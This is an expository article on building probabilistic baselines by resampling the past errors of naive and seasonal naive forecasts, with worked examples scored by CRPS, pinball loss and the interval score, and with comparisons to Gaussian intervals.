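# Resampling the Errors of a Naive Forecast: A Baseline for Probabilistic Forecasting

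## Point forecasts, predictive distributions and how they are scored

A naive forecast predicts that a quantity will repeat an earlier value. For example, it might predict that tomorrow's temperature will equal today's, or that electricity at nine next Tuesday will cost what it did at nine last Tuesday. Forecasters use such rules as baselines because a more elaborate method is worth the extra effort only if it beats them, and many do not. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, cites forecasting researcher Steve Morlidge's finding that half of the forecasts across several businesses were no better than repeating the last value.

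A naive forecast is a single number. Its past errors show how far it tends to miss, so adding them to a new forecast gives a distribution of possible outcomes. The baseline can then also be compared with probabilistic methods, from regressions to large neural networks, and it needs no training. Comparing them requires some definitions and a few formulas, most of them from statistics and meteorology.

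### Numbers and distributions

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, $y_1, y_2, \dots$, such as hourly electricity prices or weekly hospital admissions. A forecast of $y_{t+h}$ made at time $t$ has horizon $h$, the number of steps ahead. Many series have a pattern that repeats every $m$ steps, where $m$ is the season length. Hourly prices have a daily season of $m = 24$ and a weekly one of $m = 168$.

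A point forecast, written $\hat y_{t+h|t}$, gives one number for $y_{t+h}$. A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every range of outcomes. Its cumulative distribution function $F(z)$ is the probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, and its quantile at level $\tau$ is the value that the outcome will be at or below with probability $\tau$.

A shop deciding how much stock to hold needs to know the distribution of demand. Suppose it expects to sell 100 loaves tomorrow, and loses 9 units of money for every customer it turns away and 1 for every loaf left over. If it bakes 100, it will run out on roughly half of all days. Baking one more loaf is worthwhile as long as nine times the chance of selling it exceeds the chance of throwing it away. The two are equal when the probability that demand does not exceed the stock is 0.9. So the shop needs the 0.9 quantile of demand, which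 the point forecast of 100 does not provide.

The two naive forecasts differ in which past value they repeat. The random-walk forecast repeats the most recent one at every horizon:

$$\hat y_{t+h|t} = y_t .$$

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier:

$$\hat y_{t+h|t} = y_{t+h-mk},$$

where $k$ is the smallest whole number for which $mk \ge h$. For horizons up to one season $k$ is 1. Further ahead, the value one season earlier still lies in the future, so the formula steps back by as many whole seasons as it takes to reach an actual observation. When a series has several seasons, *Low-hanging fruit* recommends the dominant one: last Wednesday's sales for next Wednesday, if weekdays differ more than months do.

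The forecast error is the observed value minus its forecast,

$$e_{t+h|t} = y_{t+h} - \hat y_{t+h|t},$$

so a positive error means that the outcome came in above the forecast. Statisticians call it a residual when they compute it on the data used to build the forecast. For the random-walk forecast the error is simply the change in the series over $h$ steps.

### Coverage and sharpness

One way to check a predictive distribution is to compare an interval's coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it, with the share that should. For example, the central 90% interval runs from the 0.05 to the 0.95 quantile and should contain about 90% of outcomes.

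Good coverage is easy to get. Take all past values of the series, ignore their order, and read the quantiles off the list: with 100 observations, the fifth-largest serves as the 0.95 quantile. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast. If the series keeps the same overall distribution, the intervals will cover as promised, yet they are the same in a heatwave as in a cold snap and wide enough for both. (If the series drifts, as share prices do, even the coverage fails.)

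Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, measured the problem in a simulation. At each of 10,000 steps they drew a number $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution, to stand for the current state of the weather, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. Four imaginary forecasters competed:

- The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues exactly the distribution that generates the outcome.
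- The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster blends the right distribution half and half with a copy shifted by one unit, up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised the example, picks at random among three faulty distributions: one half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one too wide.

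| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width | Average CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

The four forecasts have nearly the same coverage, but their intervals differ in width, and the climatological intervals are 41% wider than the ideal ones. Sharpness is the narrowness of a predictive distribution, regardless of the outcome. Gneiting and colleagues propose that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest distribution that is still calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Sharpness alone does not make a forecast good, because a narrow interval can be centred on the wrong number. The score in the last column of the table accounts for both sharpness and calibration.

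### Pinball loss, CRPS and the interval score

The simplest of these scores grades one quantile. For a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, and an outcome $y$, the pinball loss is

$$L_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, the pinball loss is 0.9 for each loaf short and 0.1 for each loaf too many, which is the shop's cost divided by ten. The reasoning that led the shop to the 0.9 quantile applies at every level $\tau$, so the true $\tau$-quantile gives the lowest expected loss. At $\tau = 0.5$, forecasts that are too low and too high are penalized equally, and the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

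The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades the whole distribution:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf 1\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2 \, dz ,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. At every threshold $z$ the forecast contains a probability that the outcome will be no higher than $z$. The score takes the squared gap between that probability and what happened, and adds up the gaps over all thresholds. An equivalent form, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend where the integral has no closed form, needs only random draws from the forecast:

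$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb E|X - y| - \tfrac12\, \mathbb E|X - X'| ,$$

with $X$ and $X'$ two independent draws from $F$. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, without which the best strategy would be to put everything on one number.

Suppose the shop's forecast gives equal probability to 90, 100 and 110 loaves, and customers ask for 105. The three values are 15, 5 and 5 loaves from the outcome, an average of 8.33. Two independent draws from the forecast differ by 8.89 on average. The CRPS is the first average minus half the second, or 8.33 − 4.44 = 3.89 loaves. A point forecast of 100 has no spread to subtract, so its CRPS is its absolute error, 5 loaves. The CRPS is in the units of the data and measures point forecasts and distributions on the same scale.

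CRPS and pinball loss are closely related. *CRPS Learning* (2021), a paper on combining probabilistic forecasts, gives the identity and its approximation with $M$ evenly spaced quantiles $q_1, \dots, q_M$:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = 2 \int_0^1 L_\tau\bigl(F^{-1}(\tau), y\bigr)\, d\tau \;\approx\; \frac{2}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} L_{\tau_i}(q_i, y).$$

The average pinball loss over many quantiles is therefore about half the CRPS. For the shop, the average over all quantile levels is 1.94 and the CRPS is 3.89.

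Some papers omit the factor of two but still label the score CRPS. *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting* (Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues, 2022) reports as CRPS an average pinball score over 99 percentiles. Its best model by this measure scores 1.299, and the median of the same forecasts has a mean absolute error of 3.564. Comparing these figures directly would suggest that the full distribution lowers the loss of the point forecast by 64%, but after the first figure is doubled to 2.60, the reduction is only 27%. The paper's CRPS values can be compared with each other, because they all omit the same factor, but not with an absolute error or another paper's CRPS.

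Where a forecast consists only of an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1 - \alpha$, the usual measure is the interval score, also called the Winkler score:

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha(l, u; y) = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbf 1\{y < l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - u)\,\mathbf 1\{y > u\} .$$

The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty of $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so an outcome one unit outside adds as much to the score as twenty units of extra width. The score also equals the sum of the pinball losses of the two endpoints, at levels $\alpha/2$ and $1 - \alpha/2$, multiplied by $2/\alpha$.

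Coverage and average width, reported side by side, can favour the wrong interval forecast. Gneiting and Raftery showed this with a simulated series whose volatility changes from step to step. They compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 forecasts, and each covered between 94.98% and 95.08% of outcomes. Intervals from the true distribution at each step had an average width of 4.00. Intervals designed to minimise average width at that coverage averaged 3.79. They achieved this by narrowing when volatility was high, and at the highest volatility they shrank to a single point, just when a user would most want a warning. The true intervals had the best interval score, 9.55, compared with 10.64 for the minimum-width intervals. Intervals from the long-run distribution had an average width of 5.45 and the worst score, 16.09.

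### Proper scores

The interval score favours the true intervals by design. A score is proper if, in expectation, no forecast does better than the true distribution. In symbols, when outcomes come from a distribution $G$,

$$\mathbb E_{y \sim G}\, S(G, y) \le \mathbb E_{y \sim G}\, S(F, y) \quad \text{for every forecast } F ,$$

and the score is strictly proper if only $G$ itself reaches the minimum. For the CRPS a short calculation is enough. At threshold $z$ the outcome is at most $z$ with probability $G(z)$, so the expected squared gap is

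$$G(z)\bigl(1 - G(z)\bigr) + \bigl(F(z) - G(z)\bigr)^2 .$$

The forecaster controls only the second term, which vanishes when $F(z) = G(z)$. The first term remains however good the forecast is.

Improper scores can look sensible and still reward bad forecasts. One example is the linear score, which is the probability density a forecast placed on the value that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery tested it on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead, each built from five runs of a weather model. The runs were too close together, with typical errors 1.55 times as large as the spread between them. Gneiting and Raftery looked for the multiple of the spread that gave the best average score. For the CRPS it was 1.62, close to the ratio of errors to spread. For the linear score it was 0.05, which would shrink an already overconfident forecast to a twentieth of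 its spread. For the logarithmic score, which is also proper, it was 2.41. Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best expected score, so two proper scores can rank wrong forecasts differently.

Which distribution is correct also depends on what the forecaster can observe. Without knowledge of $\mu$, the climatological distribution in the earlier simulation is the correct one, and the lowest achievable CRPS is about 0.78. Knowing $\mu$ lowers it to 0.56. Similarly, a complex model that beats a calibrated baseline has used information that the baseline leaves out.

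### Skill scores and the choice of baseline

A CRPS of 3.89 loaves means little by itself, and nobody can average it with a CRPS in euros. The skill score removes the units by dividing a method's average loss by that of a baseline on the same forecasts:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss of the method}}{\text{loss of the baseline}} .$$

A skill score of zero means the forecast is no better than the baseline, a negative score means it is worse, and a score of 1 requires a loss of zero. Probabilistic forecasts usually cannot reach 1, and *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* criticizes the whole format for this. In the simulation above, the ideal forecaster cannot improve, but its skill against the climatological forecaster is 1 − 0.56/0.78, or 28%. The same forecasts have a skill of 8% against Hamill's forecaster, because the baseline loss in the denominator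 is lower.

In practice, the choice of benchmark has a large effect on how skilful a forecast appears. Pappenberger, Ramos and colleagues (2015), in *How do I know if my forecasts are better?*, compared 23 benchmarks for the European Flood Awareness System, which forecasts river flow across the continent. The system easily beat its usual benchmark at the time, long-term averages of river flow, and so appeared to have a lot of what the paper calls "naïve skill". The hardest benchmark to beat overall repeated the latest observed rainfall and temperature and fed them through the same river model. They also surveyed 120 articles in the field and found that 31% used climatology as the benchmark, 8% used the last observed value, and most evaluations relied on a single, arbitrary choice.

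Comparing a method's predictive distribution with a naive point forecast also exaggerates the method's skill, though less obviously. If errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the point forecast has an expected CRPS of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma$, which is its mean absolute error. Putting the correct normal distribution around the same forecast lowers the expected CRPS to $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$. The method then shows a skill of 29% even though its central estimate is no better. Giving the baseline its own error distribution removes this advantage.

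## How past errors are resampled into a predictive distribution

The baseline's error distribution comes from its own past errors over a stretch of data called the calibration window. Drawing from these errors at random gives a bootstrapped naive forecast, and building one takes five steps:

1. For each time in the calibration window, compute the naive forecast from the data available $h$ steps earlier.
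2. Subtract that forecast from the observed value. This gives $k$ errors, $e_1, \dots, e_k$.
3. Draw one of the errors at random and put it back, so that it can come up again.
4. Add the drawn error to the new forecast $\hat y$ to get one simulated outcome.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, sort the simulated outcomes and read off the quantiles.

For one step ahead, the random draws only approximate a distribution that the forecaster could write down directly. Every error has the same chance of coming up, so endless draws would give

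$$\hat F(z) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf 1\{\hat y + e_i \le z\},$$

which puts probability $1/k$ on each of the values $\hat y + e_i$. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, skip the draws. Their quantile at level $p$ is the forecast plus the error at position $\lfloor kp \rfloor + 1$ in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding down. Drawing becomes useful once a forecast has to combine several errors, as it does further ahead.

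Resampling the errors instead of the values keeps the distribution close to the current level of the series. Lee and Scholtes compared the two on monthly exchange rates, adjusted for inflation, between the dollar and nine other currencies, using 120 months of data at a time. Intervals taken from past values should have covered 80% of the next month's rates and covered between 38% and 68%, depending on the currency. Intervals taken from past forecast errors covered between 76% and 84%. (The forecasts came from a simple autoregression, which for such series is close to repeating the last value.)

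### Origins

In 1971, before the term "bootstrap" was in use, Williams and Goodman proposed forecasting from each point in a series and using the collected errors to set intervals for later forecasts. As Gardner (1988) describes the procedure, the forecaster fits a model, forecasts, records the errors, adds one observation, refits the model, and continues to the end of the series. Gardner called this so tedious that nobody appeared to have reported an application since. It takes little work for a naive forecast, which has no model to refit. The forecaster only subtracts a shifted copy of the series from the original.

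In 1979, the statistician Bradley Efron gave drawing with replacement its general theory and named it the bootstrap. To find out how much an estimate, such as an average, would vary from one sample to the next, he drew new samples from the original sample and recomputed the estimate on each. Forecasters resample past errors in the same way.

The section *Prediction intervals* in Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice* applies resampling to a random-walk forecast of the Dow Jones index, whose last value was 3,830. A normal distribution gives a 95% interval for the next day of 3,787 to 3,873, which is symmetric around the forecast. Resampling gives 3,781 to 3,871, which extends 49 points below the forecast and 41 above it because the past errors were lopsided. *Beyond Point Forecasts*, a recent survey by Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), classes resampling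 among the "model-agnostic" methods, which add uncertainty estimates to any existing forecast without changing the underlying model.

### A quarterly example

Suppose a firm has three years of quarterly sales. The seasonal naive forecast for each quarter is sales in the same quarter a year earlier, so the second and third years give eight errors.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, year 1 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
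| Sales, year 2 | 22 | 33 | 49 | 44 |
| Sales, year 3 | 25 | 32 | 54 | 60 |
| Errors, year 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Errors, year 3 | 3 | −1 | 5 | 16 |

The forecast for the first quarter of year 4 is 25. Adding the eight errors and sorting gives 24, 24, 27, 28, 28, 29, 30 and 41, each with probability one eighth. By Lee and Scholtes's rule the median is 28 and the central 50% interval runs from 27 to 30. The 80% interval runs from 24 to 41, which is already the whole range. (A forecaster could also use these errors to build a Gaussian or a conformal interval.)

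If sales turn out to be 31, the eight values differ from the outcome by 4.63 on average, and two independent draws from them differ from each other by 4.84 on average. This gives a CRPS of 2.20. The point forecast of 25 would have scored 6.

### Centring

Many bootstrap procedures subtract the average error from every error before drawing, so that the errors average zero. The average here is 3.875, and subtracting it lowers all eight values, to between 20.1 and 37.1. The spread stays the same, but the CRPS rises to 5.11.

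The average error of a seasonal naive forecast is the average growth of the series over one season, and centring the errors removes it. The centred forecast gives a five-in-eight probability that sales will fall below their level of a year earlier, but in the data this happened in two quarters out of eight.

Centring past errors is harmless for an ordinary regression with an intercept, because its residuals already average zero, but the errors of a naive forecast need not. Lee and Scholtes tested forecasts biased by one standard deviation of the noise. One step ahead, standard model-based 80% intervals, which assume that errors average zero, covered 59% of outcomes, while 80% intervals built from the uncentred errors covered 78%.

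Software may centre the errors without the user noticing. When a user asks for a bootstrap, fable, a forecasting package for R, samples from the model's residuals (RDocumentation, *generate.RW*). As of 2024, the package's code first subtracted the residuals' mean, which removes any average growth from the simulated forecasts. To keep that growth, a user has to add a drift term to the naive model.

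Still, past growth may not continue. If sales had been 22, the uncentred forecast would have scored 4.45 and the centred one 1.52. A single jump, from 44 to 60, also accounts for more than half of the average error. The average error is about twice its standard error of 1.9, which is suggestive but weak evidence with only eight observations. Keeping the mean makes sense when growth has been steady over the window. When the mean is small compared with its standard error, centring mostly removes noise. Some epidemic baselines deliberately remove growth by adding the negative of every past change to the sample.

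### Errors from inside or outside the sample

For most forecasting methods, fitting shrinks the errors on the data used, so those errors are too small to represent forecast errors. In *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition*, which used 1,001 series from a forecasting contest, about the expected share of observations fell outside the intervals during fitting, but far more did in actual forecasting. One remedy is to compute each error with a model fitted without the outcome it predicts. *Bootstrap prediction inference of nonlinear autoregressive models* (2024) does this to correct intervals that contain too few outcomes.

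A plain naive forecast avoids this problem because it predicts each past quarter from one earlier value and has no estimated parameters, so its residuals are also genuine forecast errors. It also provides more of them. In their simulations, Lee and Scholtes reserved 30 of 120 observations for fitting, which left 90 one-step errors. The naive forecast would have left 119.

The exemption no longer holds if the forecaster tries several season lengths or windows and keeps the one that gave the smallest errors. That choice is a form of fitting, so the forecaster needs fresh data to check it.

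### The length of the calibration window

A longer window gives more errors and therefore steadier quantiles. If the errors are independent and have density $f$, the standard error of the estimated quantile $q_p$ is roughly

$$\mathrm{se}(\hat q_p) \approx \frac{1}{f(q_p)} \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}} .$$

Lee and Scholtes prove a more general version that allows for correlated errors, which usually make the estimate less precise. The density in the denominator is small in the tails, so extreme quantiles need the most data. For normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the estimated 0.9 quantile is $0.24\,\sigma$ with 50 errors and $0.09\,\sigma$ with 365. For the 0.99 quantile, it is still $0.20\,\sigma$ with 365 errors.

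A long window can also contain errors from conditions that no longer hold. If a calm year is followed by turbulence, a 365-day window still consists mostly of calm days a month later, so its intervals are too narrow. A 30-day window would by then contain only turbulent days, but 30 errors are too few to estimate the 0.99 quantile reliably.

Lee and Scholtes suggest exponential weights as an extension, so that recent errors count more. If each error gets a weight $\lambda$ times that of the one after it, a long record has about the precision of $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ equally weighted errors, or 99 when $\lambda = 0.98$. Old errors then lose influence gradually, but the forecaster still has to decide how fast.

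### Pooling errors or keeping them apart

The quarterly example pooled the errors from all four quarters, so the jump of 16 from a fourth quarter was included in a forecast for a first quarter. Using only first-quarter errors would have left two values, 27 and 28, and given a CRPS of 3.25. Pooling scored better here, but mostly because two errors are too few to describe a distribution.

With more data, resampling errors separately for each hour can become better than pooling them. Suppose that errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in half the hours of the day and 3 in the other half. A pooled 90% interval extends 3.85 on either side of the forecast. It covers almost every outcome in the quiet hours but only 80% in the volatile ones. Separate intervals would extend 1.64 in the quiet hours and 4.93 in the volatile ones, and would cover 90% of outcomes in both. Both methods average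 90% coverage over the day, so checking only the average would not reveal the problem with pooling.

A year of hourly data gives 8,760 errors if they are pooled, but only 365 for each hour of the day if the hours are kept separate. A sample of 365 is plenty for estimating the 0.9 quantile but small for the 0.99 quantile.

A compromise is to divide each error by the typical spread of errors at its hour, pool the results, and multiply each draw by the spread for the hour being forecast. This assumes that the error distributions for different hours differ in spread but not in shape. Estima, which makes econometrics software, recommends the same approach for models in which volatility changes over time. Each error is divided by its standard deviation at the time before it is drawn, because errors from a volatile period are not representative of a calm one.

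### Several steps ahead

There are two ways to get a distribution for $h$ steps ahead. The direct way is to collect $h$-step errors and add those to the forecast. The other is to simulate a path. *Prediction intervals* sets out the procedure: draw a one-step error, add it to the forecast, treat the sum as if it were the next observation, forecast again from there, and continue. For the random-walk forecast, the simulated value after $h$ steps is the last observation plus $h$ separate draws:

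$$y^*_{T+h} = y_T + e^*_1 + e^*_2 + \dots + e^*_h .$$

If the centred errors are drawn independently, the spread of the simulated paths grows with $\sqrt h$, where $h$ is the number of steps ahead. Actual changes, however, are often correlated. If each change has variance $\sigma^2$ and neighbouring changes have correlation $\rho$, the two-step error has variance $2\sigma^2(1+\rho)$, whereas independent draws give $2\sigma^2$. The simulated spread is therefore too wide when changes tend to reverse ($\rho < 0$) and too narrow when they tend to continue ($\rho > 0$).

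Lee and Scholtes simulated series from $y_t = 0.85\,y_{t-1} + u_t$, where $u_t$ is random noise with standard deviation 1, and applied the random-walk forecast to them. Ten steps ahead, 80% intervals that widened with $\sqrt h$ covered 92% of outcomes, while intervals from the direct ten-step errors covered 76%. Because these series tend to return to their mean, the ten-step change has a standard deviation of only 2.41, compared with 3.29 for the sum of ten independent one-step changes.

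The direct intervals fell slightly short because ten-step errors overlap. Consecutive errors share nine of their ten changes, so the 81 errors in the simulation carry much less information than 81 independent errors would. Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for horizons of up to ten steps.

For the seasonal naive forecast, the two methods give the same distribution up to one season ahead, because each path needs only one draw. Beyond that, they differ. In the quarterly example, the forecast for the first quarter of year 5 is again 25, and the data contain only four two-year errors: 5, 2, 4 and 20. Adding these errors directly to the forecast gives 27, 29, 30 and 45. Each path instead adds two draws from the eight one-year errors, which gives values from 23 to 57. A path reaches 57 only if it draws the error of 16 twice, which has a probability of 1 in 64. Both distributions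 have a mean of 32.75.

### Drawing a whole day at once

Some decisions depend on prices in several hours together. A battery owner needs the gap between tomorrow's cheapest and most expensive hours, and a large electricity consumer needs the day's total cost. If the forecaster draws a separate past day for each hour, high errors in some hours will tend to cancel low errors in others. Real errors within a day mostly have the same sign, because a cold or windless day affects all hours.

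If the 24 hourly errors are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, the daily total has a standard deviation of $4.9\,\sigma$. If every pair of hours has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is $17.3\,\sigma$. In that case, drawing each hour's error separately would make the distribution of the total less than a third as wide as it should be.

The solution is to pick one past day at random and use all 24 of its errors. Estima likewise recommends sampling all the errors of one date together in models with several variables, to keep the covariance among them. The distribution for each single hour is the same as with separate draws, so a CRPS computed hour by hour does not distinguish the two methods. For horizons of several days, the forecaster can draw runs of consecutive days. *Uncertainty Quantification*, a chapter of course notes, describes this block bootstrap for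 time series and recommends longer blocks when the correlation over time is stronger.

### Outcomes outside the record

A one-step-ahead resampled forecast gives no probability to anything beyond the largest past error. If the next error is drawn independently from the same distribution as the $k$ past errors, it exceeds them all with probability $1/(k+1)$. With a year of daily errors, that happens about once a year. With eight errors, the chance is 11% at each end, so the full range should cover only 78% of outcomes on average. The 80% interval in the quarterly example was therefore too narrow even at its widest.

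Adding a little random noise to each draw fills the gaps between past errors and slightly extends their range. peshbeen's *Probabilistic Forecasting*, the guide to a Python library, lists this kernel-based sampling alongside the ordinary bootstrap. The added noise is not enough to estimate how bad a much rarer event would be, which requires more data or an assumption about the shape of the tail.

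Resampling can also produce impossible values. If a clinic had 3 cases last week and one of the past changes was a fall of 10, one of the simulated outcomes will be −7. Hyndman (2014), in *Forecasting within limits*, keeps forecasts positive by working with logarithms. For a naive forecast this has a simple meaning. The error on the log scale is $\log y_i - \log \hat y_i$, and adding it to $\log \hat y$ and transforming back gives

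$$\hat y \cdot \frac{y_i}{\hat y_i} .$$

The forecaster multiplies the new forecast by a past ratio of outcome to forecast. In the quarterly example, the jump from 44 to 60 becomes a rise of 36%, and the largest simulated value drops from 41 to 34.1. Whether this improves the forecast depends on whether errors grow with the level of the series. Quantiles keep their probability levels when the forecaster transforms them back, as *Prediction intervals* notes, so the interval keeps its coverage but becomes asymmetric.

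The logarithm of zero is undefined, and zeros are common in counts. *Forecasting with transformations*, part of the documentation for the fable package, describes the usual fix of taking $\log(y+1)$. Simulated values can still be negative. If a series once fell from 3 to 0 and is now 0, repeating that change on the transformed scale gives $1 \times \tfrac14 - 1 = -0.75$.

The simplest remedy is truncation, which sets every negative value to zero. If the quantity being forecast cannot be negative, truncation can never worsen the CRPS. It removes the penalty for any probability the forecast puts below zero and leaves $F(z)$ unchanged for every $z \ge 0$. The truncated forecast may still put too much probability on exactly zero.

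### Choosing errors from similar conditions

Resampling also assumes that the next error will resemble the past ones, whatever the present conditions. Lee and Scholtes show that if the data are stationary (their statistical behaviour stays the same over time), intervals from past errors approach the right coverage as the record grows, even when the forecasting model is wrong. For a naive forecast it is enough that the errors are stationary, so the level of the series can wander as long as its changes are stationary. But this coverage is an average over all conditions, so intervals can achieve it even if they are too wide in every calm week and too narrow in every turbulent one.

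In *Robust Nonparametric Distribution Forecast with Backtest-Based Bootstrap and Adaptive Residual Selection*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) resample only errors from similar conditions. Their method, developed at Amazon, starts with a backtest, which trains the model on data up to some date, forecasts what came next, then moves the date forward and repeats. It stores each error with its circumstances, such as the horizon, the size of the forecast or the price of the product. A selector then picks the errors that suit the new forecast. The selector can be a simple rule based on the variables most closely related to the errors, or a decision tree that predicts errors from their circumstances.

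Wang and colleagues either add the selected errors directly to the new forecast or rescale them first, dividing each error by its original forecast and multiplying by the new one. For a one-step naive forecast, rescaling is equivalent to resampling errors on the log scale.

One test used daily sales of 76 products and four forecasting models. It measured the average gap, over quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9, between a quantile's level and the share of outcomes below that quantile. Compared with resampling fitted residuals, the additive version reduced this gap by 32% to 73%, depending on the model, and the scaled version by 63% to 87%. Gains over neural networks that produce their own distributions were less consistent. On hourly data from the M4 forecasting competition, DeepAR, a widely used network, had a gap of 0.102 with its own distribution, 0.100 with added errors and 0.104 with scaled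 errors.

These results do not show how much the selection contributes, because the method also replaces fitted residuals with genuine forecast errors and no published comparison tests it with the selector turned off. The measure also does not account for sharpness, so a climatological forecast can do well on it. Wang and colleagues report that other measures, including the pinball loss, led to broadly the same conclusions, but they do not give the numbers.

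The Python library skforecast now offers a simple form of selection. It can sort past errors into bins by the size of the forecast and draw from the bin that matches the new forecast. For a naive forecast, this means drawing from the changes that followed earlier values close to the current one. With ten equal bins, each holds a tenth of the errors, which makes the standard error of every quantile about three times as large. Binning therefore helps only if the errors differ considerably between bins.

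## Gaussian and conformal alternatives built from the same errors

Two common alternatives to resampling reduce the past errors to a single width. A Gaussian naive forecast puts a normal distribution around the naive forecast, and a conformal naive interval extends equally far above and below that forecast.

### The Gaussian naive forecast

The quantile of a Gaussian naive forecast at level $\tau$ is

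$$\hat q_\tau = \hat y + z_\tau\,\hat\sigma ,$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated spread of the errors and $z_\tau$ is the quantile of the standard normal distribution, such as 1.28 for $\tau = 0.9$.

The root mean square of the errors measures their spread around zero, and the standard deviation measures it around their mean. In the quarterly example, the mean error is 3.875, the root mean square is 6.33 and the standard deviation is 5.01. The mean square equals the variance plus the square of the mean error (40.1 = 25.1 + 15.0), so using the root mean square counts growth as extra uncertainty.

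*Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron, 2024) builds its Gaussian benchmark from the standard deviation of the errors but centres it on the point forecast, which leaves out the mean error. That should matter little for electricity prices, which grow little from one week to the next. For the firm's sales, the interval would be too low and not wide enough to compensate.

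### Widening over later seasons

Beyond one season ahead, the seasonal naive forecast still repeats the last observed season, so its error spans several seasons. Let $j$ be the number of full seasons that have already passed at horizon $h$, not counting the season that contains the target. The error is then a sum of $j+1$ one-season changes:

$$y_{T+h} - y_{T+h-(j+1)m} = \sum_{i=0}^{j} \bigl(y_{T+h-im} - y_{T+h-(i+1)m}\bigr).$$

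Each change has variance $\sigma^2$. If the changes are uncorrelated, their variances add up to $(j+1)\sigma^2$, which gives the formula in *Prediction intervals*:

$$\sigma_h = \sigma\sqrt{j+1}, \qquad j = \left\lfloor \frac{h-1}{m} \right\rfloor .$$

With $m = 1$ this is the random-walk forecast, whose spread grows with $\sqrt h$.

As with simulated paths, assuming uncorrelated errors can make the spread too wide or too narrow. Suppose daily sales follow a fixed weekly pattern plus independent noise. The error one week ahead is the difference between two noise values, and so is the error ten weeks ahead. The spread should therefore stay the same, but the formula makes it 41% wider in the second week than in the first.

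Growth has the opposite effect, because steady growth adds to the error in proportion to the number of seasons, while the formula's spread increases only with the square root of that number. For the first quarter of year 5, the formula gives a spread of $6.33 \times \sqrt 2 = 8.96$, but the firm's four two-year errors have a root mean square of 10.5.

### The formula in AutoGluon

AutoGluon, a machine-learning library from Amazon, offers this Gaussian baseline. An early release subtracts each value from the one a season later, takes the root mean square of the differences without first subtracting their mean, and adds normal quantiles with this scale to the forecast. If the series is no longer than one season, it uses the random-walk forecast instead.

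To count the seasons that have passed, the code uses integer division of $h$ by $m$, where the textbook divides $h-1$ by $m$. The results differ whenever $h$ is a multiple of $m$. At $h = m$ the forecast repeats the last observation, exactly one season earlier, so the spread should still be $\sigma$. The code already multiplies it by $\sqrt 2$. For the quarterly example the two versions give:

| Quarters ahead | 1 to 3 | 4 | 5 to 7 | 8 |
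|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook spread | 6.33 | 6.33 | 8.96 | 8.96 |
| AutoGluon's spread | 6.33 | 8.96 | 8.96 | 10.97 |

So the interval widens one step early. If the errors are normal and the textbook spread is right, a 90% interval at $h = m$ covers 98% of outcomes, and the expected CRPS is 3.5% higher than it should be. With hourly data and a daily season, this affects one hour in 24, which is too little to change most benchmark results. AutoGluon's 2026 development documentation still describes the errors as normal with mean zero.

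### Bias and shape in the quarterly example

For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the CRPS has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\bigl(2\Phi(z) - 1\bigr) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right], \qquad z = \frac{y - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution.

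The zero-mean version for the first quarter of year 4 has $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 6.33$, and its 80% interval runs from 16.9 to 33.1. Keeping the mean error shifts the centre to 28.9 and reduces $\sigma$ to 5.01, so the interval runs from 22.5 to 35.3. The table compares both with the bootstrapped forecasts for sales of 31 and 22.

| Forecast | CRPS if sales are 31 | CRPS if sales are 22 |
|---|---|---|
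| Gaussian, mean error kept | 1.53 | 4.44 |
| Bootstrapped, mean error kept | 2.20 | 4.45 |
| Gaussian, zero mean | 3.59 | 2.04 |
| Bootstrapped, mean error removed | 5.11 | 1.52 |

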